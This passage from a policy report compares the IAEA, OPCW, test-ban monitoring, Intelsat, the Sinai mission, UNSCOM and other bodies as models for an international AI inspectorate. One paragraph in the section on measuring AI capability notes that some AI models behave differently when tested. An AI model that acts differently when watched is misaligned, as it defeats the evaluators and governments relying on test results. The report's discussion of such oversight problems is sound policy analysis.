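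Coverage is still patchy. In 2024, by the IAEA's count, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of them also had the Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. A powerful supplier can also affect how much access the agency gets. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the July 2026 US-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement would allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium but does not require the protocol. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said he was negotiating some similar powers directly.

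### Iran from 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Once the IAEA knew where to look, its inspectors found traces of enriched uranium that Iran's declarations did not explain. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

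*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) credits sanctions on Iran with starting the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2016 to 2021. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

In May 2025 the IAEA completed an assessment of nuclear traces at three undeclared locations in Iran, which it linked to a structured secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. According to NonPro Archive (2025), the assessment described how Iran had cleaned up sites and withdrawn its acceptance of experienced inspectors. On 12 June the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

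Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. Since then, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify how much survives. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

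The IAEA stopped all verification in Iran after a second war began on 28 February 2026 (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that assigned the IAEA to supervise its nuclear terms. "In order to supervise, we need to inspect," Grossi told reporters (Tastan Sevinc, 2026). But in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors got into only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" at that meeting.

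Iran says it can't safely let inspectors into bombed sites. Its nuclear chief has also argued that the IAEA can't demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The four Western powers quote Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains.

Iran may well be hiding something, but its refusal also fits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspection that located the surviving uranium could reveal where to strike next to the two countries that bombed Iran, one of which sits on the Board that receives the reports. The IAEA says that the refusal leaves it unable to rule out diversion, but it has not concluded that any took place.

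The IAEA Board took fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant, although under the Statute it "shall" report non-compliance. It put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Russia and China can also veto any sanctions in the Security Council, so an analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the referral "an exercise in futility".

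### Who pays for the inspectors

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is about €439 million, including about €172 million for safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The safeguards budget comes to less than €1 million for each state under safeguards. The United States pays the largest basic share, 25%. It also pays the most at the UN, with a share of 22% compared with China's 20% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

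Together, the two countries are due to pay about 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Nearly a third of the 2025 contributions, €124.2 million, was unpaid when the EU commented on that year's accounts.

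The only automatic penalty is weak, because a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years of contributions. On the 2026 figures, the United States could owe almost €220 million, more than the whole annual safeguards budget, and still vote. The APLN article, co-written by a former chief of staff to two Directors General, calls the delays bullying. It also raises concerns about the voluntary contributions that now pay for much of what the regular budget doesn't, because donors choose what to support.

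The secretariat answers to all member states, but two governments can stop its work by paying late, and neither has to win a vote to do so. This is a milder version of the problem with a lead state.

### The OPCW and its inspections

The OPCW became capable much sooner. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors. The convention came into force in April 1997, and inspections began within weeks. The organisation has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million, of which the United States pays about 22%. Most staff have to leave after seven years, which prevents lifelong careers there but also means that the OPCW regularly loses its most experienced inspectors.

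The OPCW applies the same rules to all its members, including the strongest, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear-armed states from full IAEA safeguards. OPCW inspectors watched both Russia and the United States destroy their declared stocks. By July 2023, all of the world's declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. A secretariat can therefore inspect a superpower, at least when the superpower has already decided to give up the weapon. Even then, the United States kept some control through its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

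OPCW inspectors make about 240 routine visits a year to chemical plants, where they compare the site with its declaration and look for signs of banned production. Because companies worry about revealing their recipes, the inspectors' analytical instrument can run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and displays only the matches. When inspectors send samples off-site for analysis, at least two approved laboratories test them. A confidentiality annex sets out how staff must classify and handle what they learn, and a commission hears disputes about leaks.

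The blinded instrument fits Coe and Vaynman's theory because it reveals less information for each violation it can detect. An AI equivalent might run an agreed test inside a developer's own systems and report only whether the model passed. It would be harder to build because the chemists already have a list of what to look for.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The team can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection powers states have agreed to.

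No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will have helped its rival look innocent. It may also expect its rival to request an inspection in return. The power to request these inspections may still deter cheating, but we can't tell from its record whether it does.

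### Syria and the 2018 vote

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a plan with Russia to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. The convention's secretariat supplied the inspectors and procedures, while states supplied the pressure and much of the equipment, including a ship that destroyed the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

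Inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme, and chemical attacks continued. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

At first, the OPCW could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name culprits, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 at a special session to let the secretariat identify perpetrators itself. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, and Russia could not veto it.

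The new team reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil notes that Russia's backing for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

The 2018 decision also deepened divisions among OPCW members. Russia and its allies said that it turned a technical agency into a court, and votes increasingly replaced the consensus by which the OPCW had usually worked. When two former inspectors disputed the findings about an attack on the town of Douma, Russia took up their case, and the OPCW spent months defending its report. Many members might still prefer this to an inspectorate that can identify the gas used in an attack but is barred from saying who used it.

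The secretariat has had less influence over Russia itself. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. At the time of Wasil's article, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation, so other governments had to decide how far to trust the American accusation.

### Monitoring nuclear tests without a treaty in force

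The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission with about 300 staff runs the monitoring system anyway. The United States pays a little over a fifth of the commission's budget of roughly $130 million.

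The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, of which about 300 are working. Seismic stations detect tremors in the ground, underwater microphones cover the oceans, other sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The host countries generally operate the stations. The data go to a centre in Vienna, which sends them to the signatories along with a list of events, so a country with no satellites or seismologists of its own can see much the same signals as the United States.

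In October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device with a yield of less than a kiloton. The network was a little over half built, but more than twenty of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with it. The organisation had taken about ten years to reach that level.

The CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna supplies the evidence, and each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This spares the secretariat the political fights that the OPCW has had since 2018, but it leaves a small country to decide alone whether an ambiguous tremor was a test.

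The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Even then, an inspection would need 30 of the 51 votes on its Executive Council, so abstentions would help the suspected state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organisation |
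|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500 | About 300 |
| Annual budget | €439 million, including €172 million for safeguards | Roughly €80 million | Roughly $130 million |
| Largest payer | United States, 25% basic share | United States, about 22% | United States, a little over 20% |
| Hiring | Competence first, then geography; normally seven years at most | Competence first, then geography; seven years at most for most staff | Competence first, then geography; normally seven years at most |
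| Time to become capable | 15 years to a model agreement, 40 to a general tool for finding hidden programmes | Four years of preparation, then inspections within weeks | About ten years to detect a small test |

The OPCW was quick partly because states had settled its inspection rules in detail before it opened. The IAEA had to negotiate most of its powers after it opened, and it gained the most important ones only after Iraq's programme was discovered.

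### Whether weak enforcement condemns the secretariat

Critics of an international AI inspectorate can point to Syria and Iran and argue that finding violations does little good if nobody stops them. Defenders usually reply that no verifier enforces anything alone. The IAEA's two referrals of Iran to the Security Council allow a rough test of that reply, because the agency, the suspect and the article of the Statute were the same both times. Russia and China voted for the 2006 referral and sanctions followed within the year, but they voted against the 2026 referral and nobody expects sanctions. The outcomes differed because the great powers wanted different things, and a report from a lead state would have faced the same two vetoes.

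A lead state can act without the Security Council. The United States and Israel did so in June 2025, when their strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, something the IAEA could not have done. But the strikes also ended the inspections that had kept track of Iran's uranium, so governments now know less about the most dangerous material than they did before the bombing.

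Much of the charge therefore applies equally to a lead state. It still has some merit, because the Board was responsible for its own fifteen-month delay. Some decision rules also make enforcement easier than others. The 2015 deal with Iran let any participant bring back the earlier UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, although Russia and China do not accept the result. The OPCW's 2018 vote also avoided a veto, by moving the decision to a body where no state had one. An AI agreement could specify in advance what follows from a finding, such as the loss of access to advanced chips, and require a vote to prevent it.

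Enforcement is only one of the three problems. The inspectors missed the programmes in Iraq and, before 2002, in Iran because they had little authority to look beyond what those states declared and little information about undeclared activity. A lead state with good intelligence would probably have helped in both cases, as American satellites did in North Korea. Iran's refusal of access since 2025 is different, because American inspectors would hardly have found it easier to enter sites that American aircraft had bombed.

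### No scales for AI capability

An "IAEA for AI" would face a measurement problem whether a multilateral secretariat or a lead state ran it. Nuclear inspectors measure a physical substance. A kilogram of plutonium will weigh the same next year, two competent laboratories will agree on what is in a sample, and physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. AI capability has no comparable measure. A model's score depends on how testers prompt it, what tools they give it and how long they let it work, so a better technique can raise the score of the same model months after it passed. A low score shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not get the model to do the dangerous task.

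The nuclear stocktake also depends on removed material being missing from its original location. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, so the opening and closing stocks of weights would still match.

Inspecting AI also differs from inspecting uranium because some AI models behave differently when tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Rost compares six forms of oversight, one modelled on the IAEA, and suggests that disclosure works less well as the system under review becomes more capable relative to its overseer. Rost did all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, managed access, seals and the OPCW's blinded instrument all rely on the inspected item staying the same whether or not anyone is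 looking.

The objection is weaker against verification than against evaluation. Some proposals Wasil describes would have an AI agency track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, and inspectors can count chips. They could also check whether a developer ran a required test and whether the model on sale is the one tested. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also somewhat encouraging, because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. It allows chlorine for treating water but not for use in a bomb, and the OPCW has learned to work with that distinction.

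But counting chips measures an input to AI development, and computing power is much less closely tied to danger than plutonium is to bombs. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same hardware, so any limit would need regular revision, yet the IAEA took fifteen years to settle its first model agreement. An agency that could count only declared chips would also have the same limitation as the inspectors at Tuwaitha, whose figures were correct but covered only the buildings they could enter.

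## Case histories of lead states and of hand-overs

American officials were inspecting reactors abroad while the IAEA was still negotiating its first inspection rules. A lead state can begin years before a secretariat is ready, which is much of its appeal. Problems tend to arise later, when other countries want a share of control or the lead state loses interest.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

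In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to supply other countries with reactors and nuclear fuel. The IAEA was founded nearly four years later and took another three years to agree its first safeguards system. The United States did not want to wait, so it wrote inspection rights into its own supply agreements. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described this as an interim measure in congressional hearings (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). From 1956 the agreements also provided for the United States and the recipient country to consult on handing inspections over to an international agency.

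American inspectors had one advantage over any secretariat, because their own government had shipped the fuel and they knew how much there should be. Before a visit they compared the country's reports with the American shipping records and listed the differences. The embassy usually gave about three weeks' notice. At the reactor, their counts and measurements were much like those the IAEA makes now. They also matched serial numbers against the shipping documents and looked for the blue glow that used fuel gives off under water. Most of the sites were small research reactors, where an inspector could often see and count the fuel.

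The United States inspected only what it had supplied, so its inspections did not extend to Israel's French-built reactor at Dimona. It also wanted business and good relations with the countries it inspected. Some early deals included no inspections. In 1956 the United States sold India heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, and India used it in the Canadian-supplied reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The Arms Control Association lists Israel, India and Pakistan as countries that diverted American nuclear assistance to military uses.

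The United States had good reasons to hand over inspections. Other countries were starting to export reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission's staff warned that suppliers might compete by offering laxer safeguards. A common inspectorate would hold every supplier's customers to the same standard. Seaborg also argued that it would be more objective than inspection by the seller.

The Americans prepared the transfer carefully. They had written their inspection rights in almost the same words as the IAEA Statute, so the agency could take them over with little renegotiation. They also let the agency practise inspections in the United States, first on four small reactors and from 1964 on Yankee, a much larger power plant. Two of the first three inspections at Yankee came without notice. When other members resisted a complete set of rules, the United States settled for building them up in stages,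 starting with reactors under 100 megawatts. The worst argument, over how often inspectors could visit, was settled when the United States proposed tying the number of visits to a reactor's size, up to six a year at 100 megawatts.

Expiring agreements led to many of the remaining hand-overs. American policy was to move inspections to the IAEA whenever an agreement ran out or needed amending. Israel, for example, had planned to let its agreement lapse and buy fuel through the IAEA, but in December 1964 it asked to keep buying directly from the United States. The two governments then drafted a ten-year extension that required them to ask the IAEA promptly to take over the inspections.

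The first transfer, for Japan, came in September 1963, and by April 1965 the United States had concluded similar three-way agreements covering twelve countries. It made one large exception for Euratom, the nuclear agency of six western European countries. Under a 1958 agreement, Euratom inspected American-supplied material itself, which critics called self-inspection.

A country that sells advanced AI chips could similarly make inspection a condition of sale. Demand for the chips would give it leverage over buyers, and its shipping records would give inspectors something to check against. It would have no such leverage over a rival that makes its own chips, just as the American agreements did not open Soviet reactors to inspection.

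### Comsat and Intelsat

The United States was also well ahead of its allies in communications satellites. Gleason, an official of the US government's telecommunications agency, later testified that Washington led the creation of Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, partly to counter Soviet dominance in space. Washington also wanted to spread the financial risk among many countries' telephone operators.

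Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in August 1964. They appointed Comsat, a private American company set up under a 1962 law, to design, build and run the satellites instead of hiring an international staff. Comsat worked under the general direction of a committee of members. The first satellite, Early Bird, was in orbit less than eight months after the signing. The members had aimed for global coverage in late 1967 but did not achieve it until July 1969.

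Votes on the committee matched each member's share of the investment. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original shares as 61% for Comsat, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Comsat's votes alone were a majority on ordinary questions, and the other members, with 39% between them, could never outvote it.

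Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the votes of Comsat, the largest member. Britain's votes fell short of that, and those of France and West Germany combined fell short by 0.3 of a point. For some urgent decisions the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days, which was still slightly more than Britain had. Comsat therefore needed at least two partners for any of these decisions. New members would dilute everybody's share, but the agreement limited newcomers to 17% in total, so Comsat would keep at least about 50.6% however many countries joined.

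European members disliked having one company as manager, main owner and American representative, especially because most of the contracts went to American firms. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

The 1964 agreements required the committee to report by January 1969 on permanent arrangements, and to consider both keeping the existing ones and creating an organisation with its own international staff. The target for the new arrangements was January 1970, but they came into force three years late, on 12 February 1973. The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so Comsat remained in charge while the talks continued.

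The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) set out the permanent terms, which tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the satellites. Governors on the new board voted in proportion to those shares, but none could cast more than 40% of the total vote. Comsat could still deny most decisions the two-thirds majority of votes they needed. However, the board could also act if all but three governors agreed, regardless of their shares, so Comsat needed at least three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

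Comsat gave up management more slowly than it gave up votes. It kept a contract to run the technical work for six more years. At first an international Secretary General handled the remaining administration. He could observe Comsat's negotiations of major contracts but could not take part in them or supervise the company. A Director General with authority over Comsat had to take office by the end of 1976. The treaty also required the Director General to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so the new executive never needed to match Comsat's engineering staff. Comsat's contract ended in early 1979, completing the hand-over more than fourteen years after the first agreement.

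The United States could still change the organisation's prospects from outside. In the 1980s, deregulation opened the market to competing satellite companies, according to a history of the industry by Pelton (2025), a former official of both Comsat and Intelsat.

Several proposals for AI bodies take Intelsat as a model. Its voting rules could transfer fairly easily, but the incentives are different. Intelsat sold telephone circuits, so members earned a return and could see what they were getting. A testing body may instead give a member bad news about its own leading company.

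### Americans in the Sinai

After their 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed in stages to separate their armies. Under the second agreement, signed in September 1975, Israel withdrew from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the traditional invasion routes across the Sinai. A UN force patrolled the buffer zone, but Israel distrusted some of the force's contingents and remembered that Egypt had expelled an earlier UN force just before the 1967 war. Both sides wanted Americans to watch the passes.

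Congress approved the U.S. early warning system in the Sinai in October 1975, on condition that no serving military or intelligence staff operated it. E-Systems signed the contract in January 1976 and had the equipment working about five weeks later. *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported 165 American volunteers and found the checks for intelligence connections adequate.

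The technology was deliberately ordinary. Sensors in the ground, many of a type that American forces had used in Vietnam, picked up vibrations from people and vehicles. They went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic and sometimes because of camels or gazelles. Staff in watch stations looked for the cause through binoculars and night-vision devices. If they saw a violation, the base sent the same message to Egypt, Israel and the UN at once. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* describes the Americans' role, which did not include enforcement, as standing watch to alert all the parties.

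The mission reported 90 violations in four years, most of them minor. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, and could not determine who was responsible for the rest. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, reports against a close American ally should have been especially convincing. One explanation for the imbalance is that some sensor fields lay right next to the Israeli zone and far from the Egyptian one.

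GAO's *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981) called the mission "an unqualified success". Egypt and Israel both asked for civilian observers to continue, which is better evidence than an American auditor's praise. The UN force's former commander, the Finnish general Ensio Siilasvuo, thought the equipment was old-fashioned and the mission added little security, but he accepted that having Americans in the middle of the Sinai discouraged either side from attacking. A good part of the mission's value therefore came from the American presence, which better sensors would not have replaced.

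The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel gave the longer-term monitoring to the UN. Everyone involved knew that the Security Council might not agree, so on the day of the signing President Carter wrote to both leaders promising that if the UN could not provide a force, the United States would arrange a multinational one instead, according to *Origins*, a history by the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which eventually took over the monitoring.

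The UN force's mandate ran out that July. The American mission filled the gap by switching from fixed sensors to inspections by road and helicopter. The area it covered grew from about 620 to 40,000 square kilometres, while its staff fell from about 175 to 137. In May 1981 the Security Council's president announced that members could not agree on a new force. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Multinational Force and Observers (MFO)* attributes the deadlock to the Soviet Union.

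Egypt and Israel signed a protocol in August 1981 creating the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), an independent organisation with about 2,500 people. The United States paid 60% of the start-up costs. From 1983 the three governments split the annual costs equally, which gave both inspected countries a stake in the body that inspected them. The Director General had to be American, and the military commander had to come from another country. Several other countries supplied troops, but the United States sent nearly half the personnel at the start. The GAO suggested that Congress keep trying to bring in the UN, but the MFO was still operating more than forty years later.

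In one respect, this case makes the lead-state model look better than it is. Egypt and Israel both wanted the agreement to hold, and both trusted the United States enough to let it monitor them. If the United States and China agreed to limits on AI, neither could serve as the monitor, so they would have to find a third party that both trusted.

### Spies among the UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq alongside the IAEA after the 1991 Gulf War, was a multilateral body that depended heavily on the United States. The Security Council created it in April 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM reported to the Council and had a Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekéus, but few permanent staff. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and usually went on paying them. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane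 with American pilots and gave it photographs and intelligence on suspected sites.

With technical help from the leading powers, UNSCOM started quickly and worked well. Its first teams were in Iraq about two months after the Security Council's resolution. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1995 they noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. An inspectorate without that help would probably have achieved much less.

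Iraqi security units kept moving documents and equipment ahead of the inspectors. From 1996, UNSCOM listened in on their radio traffic to find out how they did it, again with help from American and other intelligence services. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to collect Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. It had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, reportedly without telling UNSCOM.

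The UNSCOM inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the security organisations that the inspectors had been investigating. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and the reports proved it at least partly right. Russia, China and France no longer supported the commission, and it never returned to Iraq.

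The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, and Iraqi oil revenue paid for them. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Iraq did not let the inspectors in until November 2002, after almost four years without UN weapons inspections. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections before the American-led invasion of March 2003 and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. American intelligence agencies had confidently said that Iraq had them, but searches after the invasion showed they were wrong.

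UNSCOM found more with American help than it could have found alone, and UNMOVIC was more accurate than the American agencies when they disagreed. An AI secretariat could reasonably accept a lead state's information if it checked that information itself and sent nothing back. It would also need the kind of staff screening Congress demanded for the Sinai. Screening staff would not be enough, because some of the spying in Iraq went through the commission's own equipment. Inspectors who brought computers into a rival's data centre would be suspected of spying in the same way.

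### The Australia Group and the vulnerability catalogue

Some shared tasks need so little staff and equipment that any competent government can host them. The Australia Group is the closest existing example of a hosted secretariat. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, made with ingredients bought partly from Western companies. In response, Australia invited fifteen countries in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. The group now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Australia's foreign ministry chairs it and provides the secretariat.

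The group has no treaty or inspectors. Members agree by consensus on lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment that need an export licence, and each puts the lists into its own law. When a member refuses such a licence, it tells the others, who consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This stops a buyer from simply trying the next country. The number of weapons the arrangement has prevented is hard to estimate because nobody can count the sales that companies never attempted.

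Members of the Australia Group have had little reason to fear Australia's role, since decisions are made by consensus, the host has no more votes than anyone else, and the work reveals few secrets. The distrust comes from outside the group. Iran and some developing countries call it a cartel that denies them legitimate technology, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Moving the secretariat to Geneva would not address that complaint. For AI, this form could suit a shared list of dangerous capabilities or an exchange of test methods, but it would be much less suitable for testing a model that one member's company wanted to keep secret from the host.

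The catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is another small service, but one government pays for it. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people using different security tools know when they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, launched the catalogue in 1999 and runs it with US government money. More than 400 organisations in about 40 countries, many of them software companies, share the work of assigning the numbers.

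On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the board of the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities that its contract to run the catalogue would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months. Within days, several board members announced an independent foundation to take over the catalogue, and a Luxembourg security centre proposed a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities. In May the EU formally opened its own vulnerability database, which a 2022 law had already required.

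Foreign users had depended on the catalogue for 25 years without agreeing on who would pay if the US government stopped. They were in the same position as the fifty countries in the Kindleberger example. If users split between the improvised alternatives, the same flaw could end up with several names, which is the confusion MITRE created the catalogue to end.

### Australia and the 1996 test ban

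Australia also led a larger effort, for the nuclear test-ban treaty, although it had neither nuclear weapons nor the most advanced technology. By August 1996 negotiators in Geneva had nearly finished the text, but their conference worked by consensus and India blocked it. India objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a fixed date, and that the treaty could not come into force without India's ratification.

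Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, and five states abstained. The manoeuvre took less than a month. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third-highest number of any country, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

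The Lowy Institute article proposes a similar role for Australia in AI verification, because Australia has no frontier developers to favour. It concedes that China and the United States are unlikely to trust an American ally equally.

The 1996 vote let Australia get around India's veto over the text, but the treaty needs India's consent to take effect. India has still not signed, which is one reason the ban is not in force. A middle power could perhaps get around a veto of an AI agreement in the same way, by moving the text out of a deadlocked forum, but that would not make the United States or China let anyone test their models.

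### Planned and forced hand-overs

| Case | Speed of start | Quality of work | Whose trust was missing | How control was shared later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safeguards | Before the IAEA existed | Good at small reactors; no reach beyond American supplies | Countries outside the deals, which had to take Washington's word | IAEA took over country by country from 1963 |
| Intelsat | First satellite in under eight months | Good, though global coverage came late | European members and the Soviet Union | Votes capped from 1973; Comsat's contract ended in 1979 |
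| Sinai missions | About five months from agreement to operation | High, for a narrow task | The Soviet Union, which opposed a UN successor | Independent force from 1982, with three equal payers from 1983 |
| UN inspectors in Iraq | About two months | High, with American help | Iraq, then Russia, China and France | New commission with its own UN staff |
| Australia Group | About a year after the UN confirmed Iraq's use of gas | Hard to measure | Countries outside the group | No hand-over; consensus from the start |
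| Vulnerability catalogue | Launched within a year of the first proposal | Widely used standard | Foreign users, after April 2025 | Many organisations assign numbers; no agreed replacement for the US as payer |
| Australia and the test ban | Under a month from deadlock to vote | Won the vote; treaty still not in force | India | International commission runs the monitoring |

Only the nuclear hand-over followed a plan the lead state had made from the start. Intelsat's founders planned a review but left its result open. In the Sinai, the planned successor never arrived, and a promised substitute took its place. The Iraq inspection body changed form because of a scandal. Users of the vulnerability catalogue began looking for alternatives because a contract was about to lapse.

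The planned hand-overs caused less disruption than the unplanned ones. Inspections and satellite services continued while control changed hands, and the American mission in the Sinai stayed until the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) was ready to take over. By contrast, Iraq went almost four years without UN weapons inspections, and the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities avoided a gap only because CISA provided funding in time.

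Deadlines worked when the party that could delay the hand-over stood to lose something by missing them. Countries that wanted more American fuel had to renew their agreements, and the United States used the renewals to bring in the IAEA. At Intelsat, Comsat lost nothing if a deadline was missed. This suggests that a lead state's mandate to run an AI body should end on a fixed date unless the other members vote to extend it. But an expiry date is dangerous if nobody is ready to take over, as the catalogue's users discovered. The members would need to name a fallback in advance, as Carter did, and train its staff on real systems, as the IAEA's inspectors trained at Yankee.

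In the orderly hand-overs, the United States also stood to gain by sharing. It wanted other reactor suppliers to follow the same rules, foreign partners to help pay for satellites, and Egypt and Israel to complete their peace. It revealed few secrets, since the reactors under inspection were civilian and the Sinai sensors were unclassified. Frontier AI tests involve some of American companies' most valuable secrets, so a government that now leads in AI may find it much harder to let an international staff take over.

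## Paired comparisons and statistical studies

A single case, such as the American mission in the Sinai, can't show how much the form of organisation contributed to the result. A fairer test compares two organisations of different forms that do the same job for the same countries. The closest example is in aviation, where one government and one international secretariat have both graded national regulators for more than 25 years.

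### Two graders of aviation safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the world's aviation safety standards. Governments apply them by licensing their own pilots, aircraft and airlines. In the early 1990s some governments were doing this badly, and ICAO had no regular way of checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its own checks in 1992 and agreed in 1994 to publish the results. ICAO's compulsory audits started in 1999.

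Both programmes assess a country's regulator and leave that regulator to oversee the airlines. They also use ICAO's standards, grouped into the same eight elements, which include aviation law, trained staff, surveillance of airlines and the ability to get safety problems fixed. The lead state in this pair therefore applies a standard that it didn't write alone.

An FAA team, which includes safety inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends about a week with the foreign regulator, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The team goes through a checklist and writes its report after returning to the United States. A country gets into Category 1 only if it meets the standards in all eight elements. If it seems to have failed one, the FAA holds final discussions with its officials and may then put it in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep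 their existing flights to the United States but can't add more, and those that don't yet fly there can't start. The FAA can also rely on other organisations' findings instead of making a visit, so its grades may partly reflect ICAO's audits.

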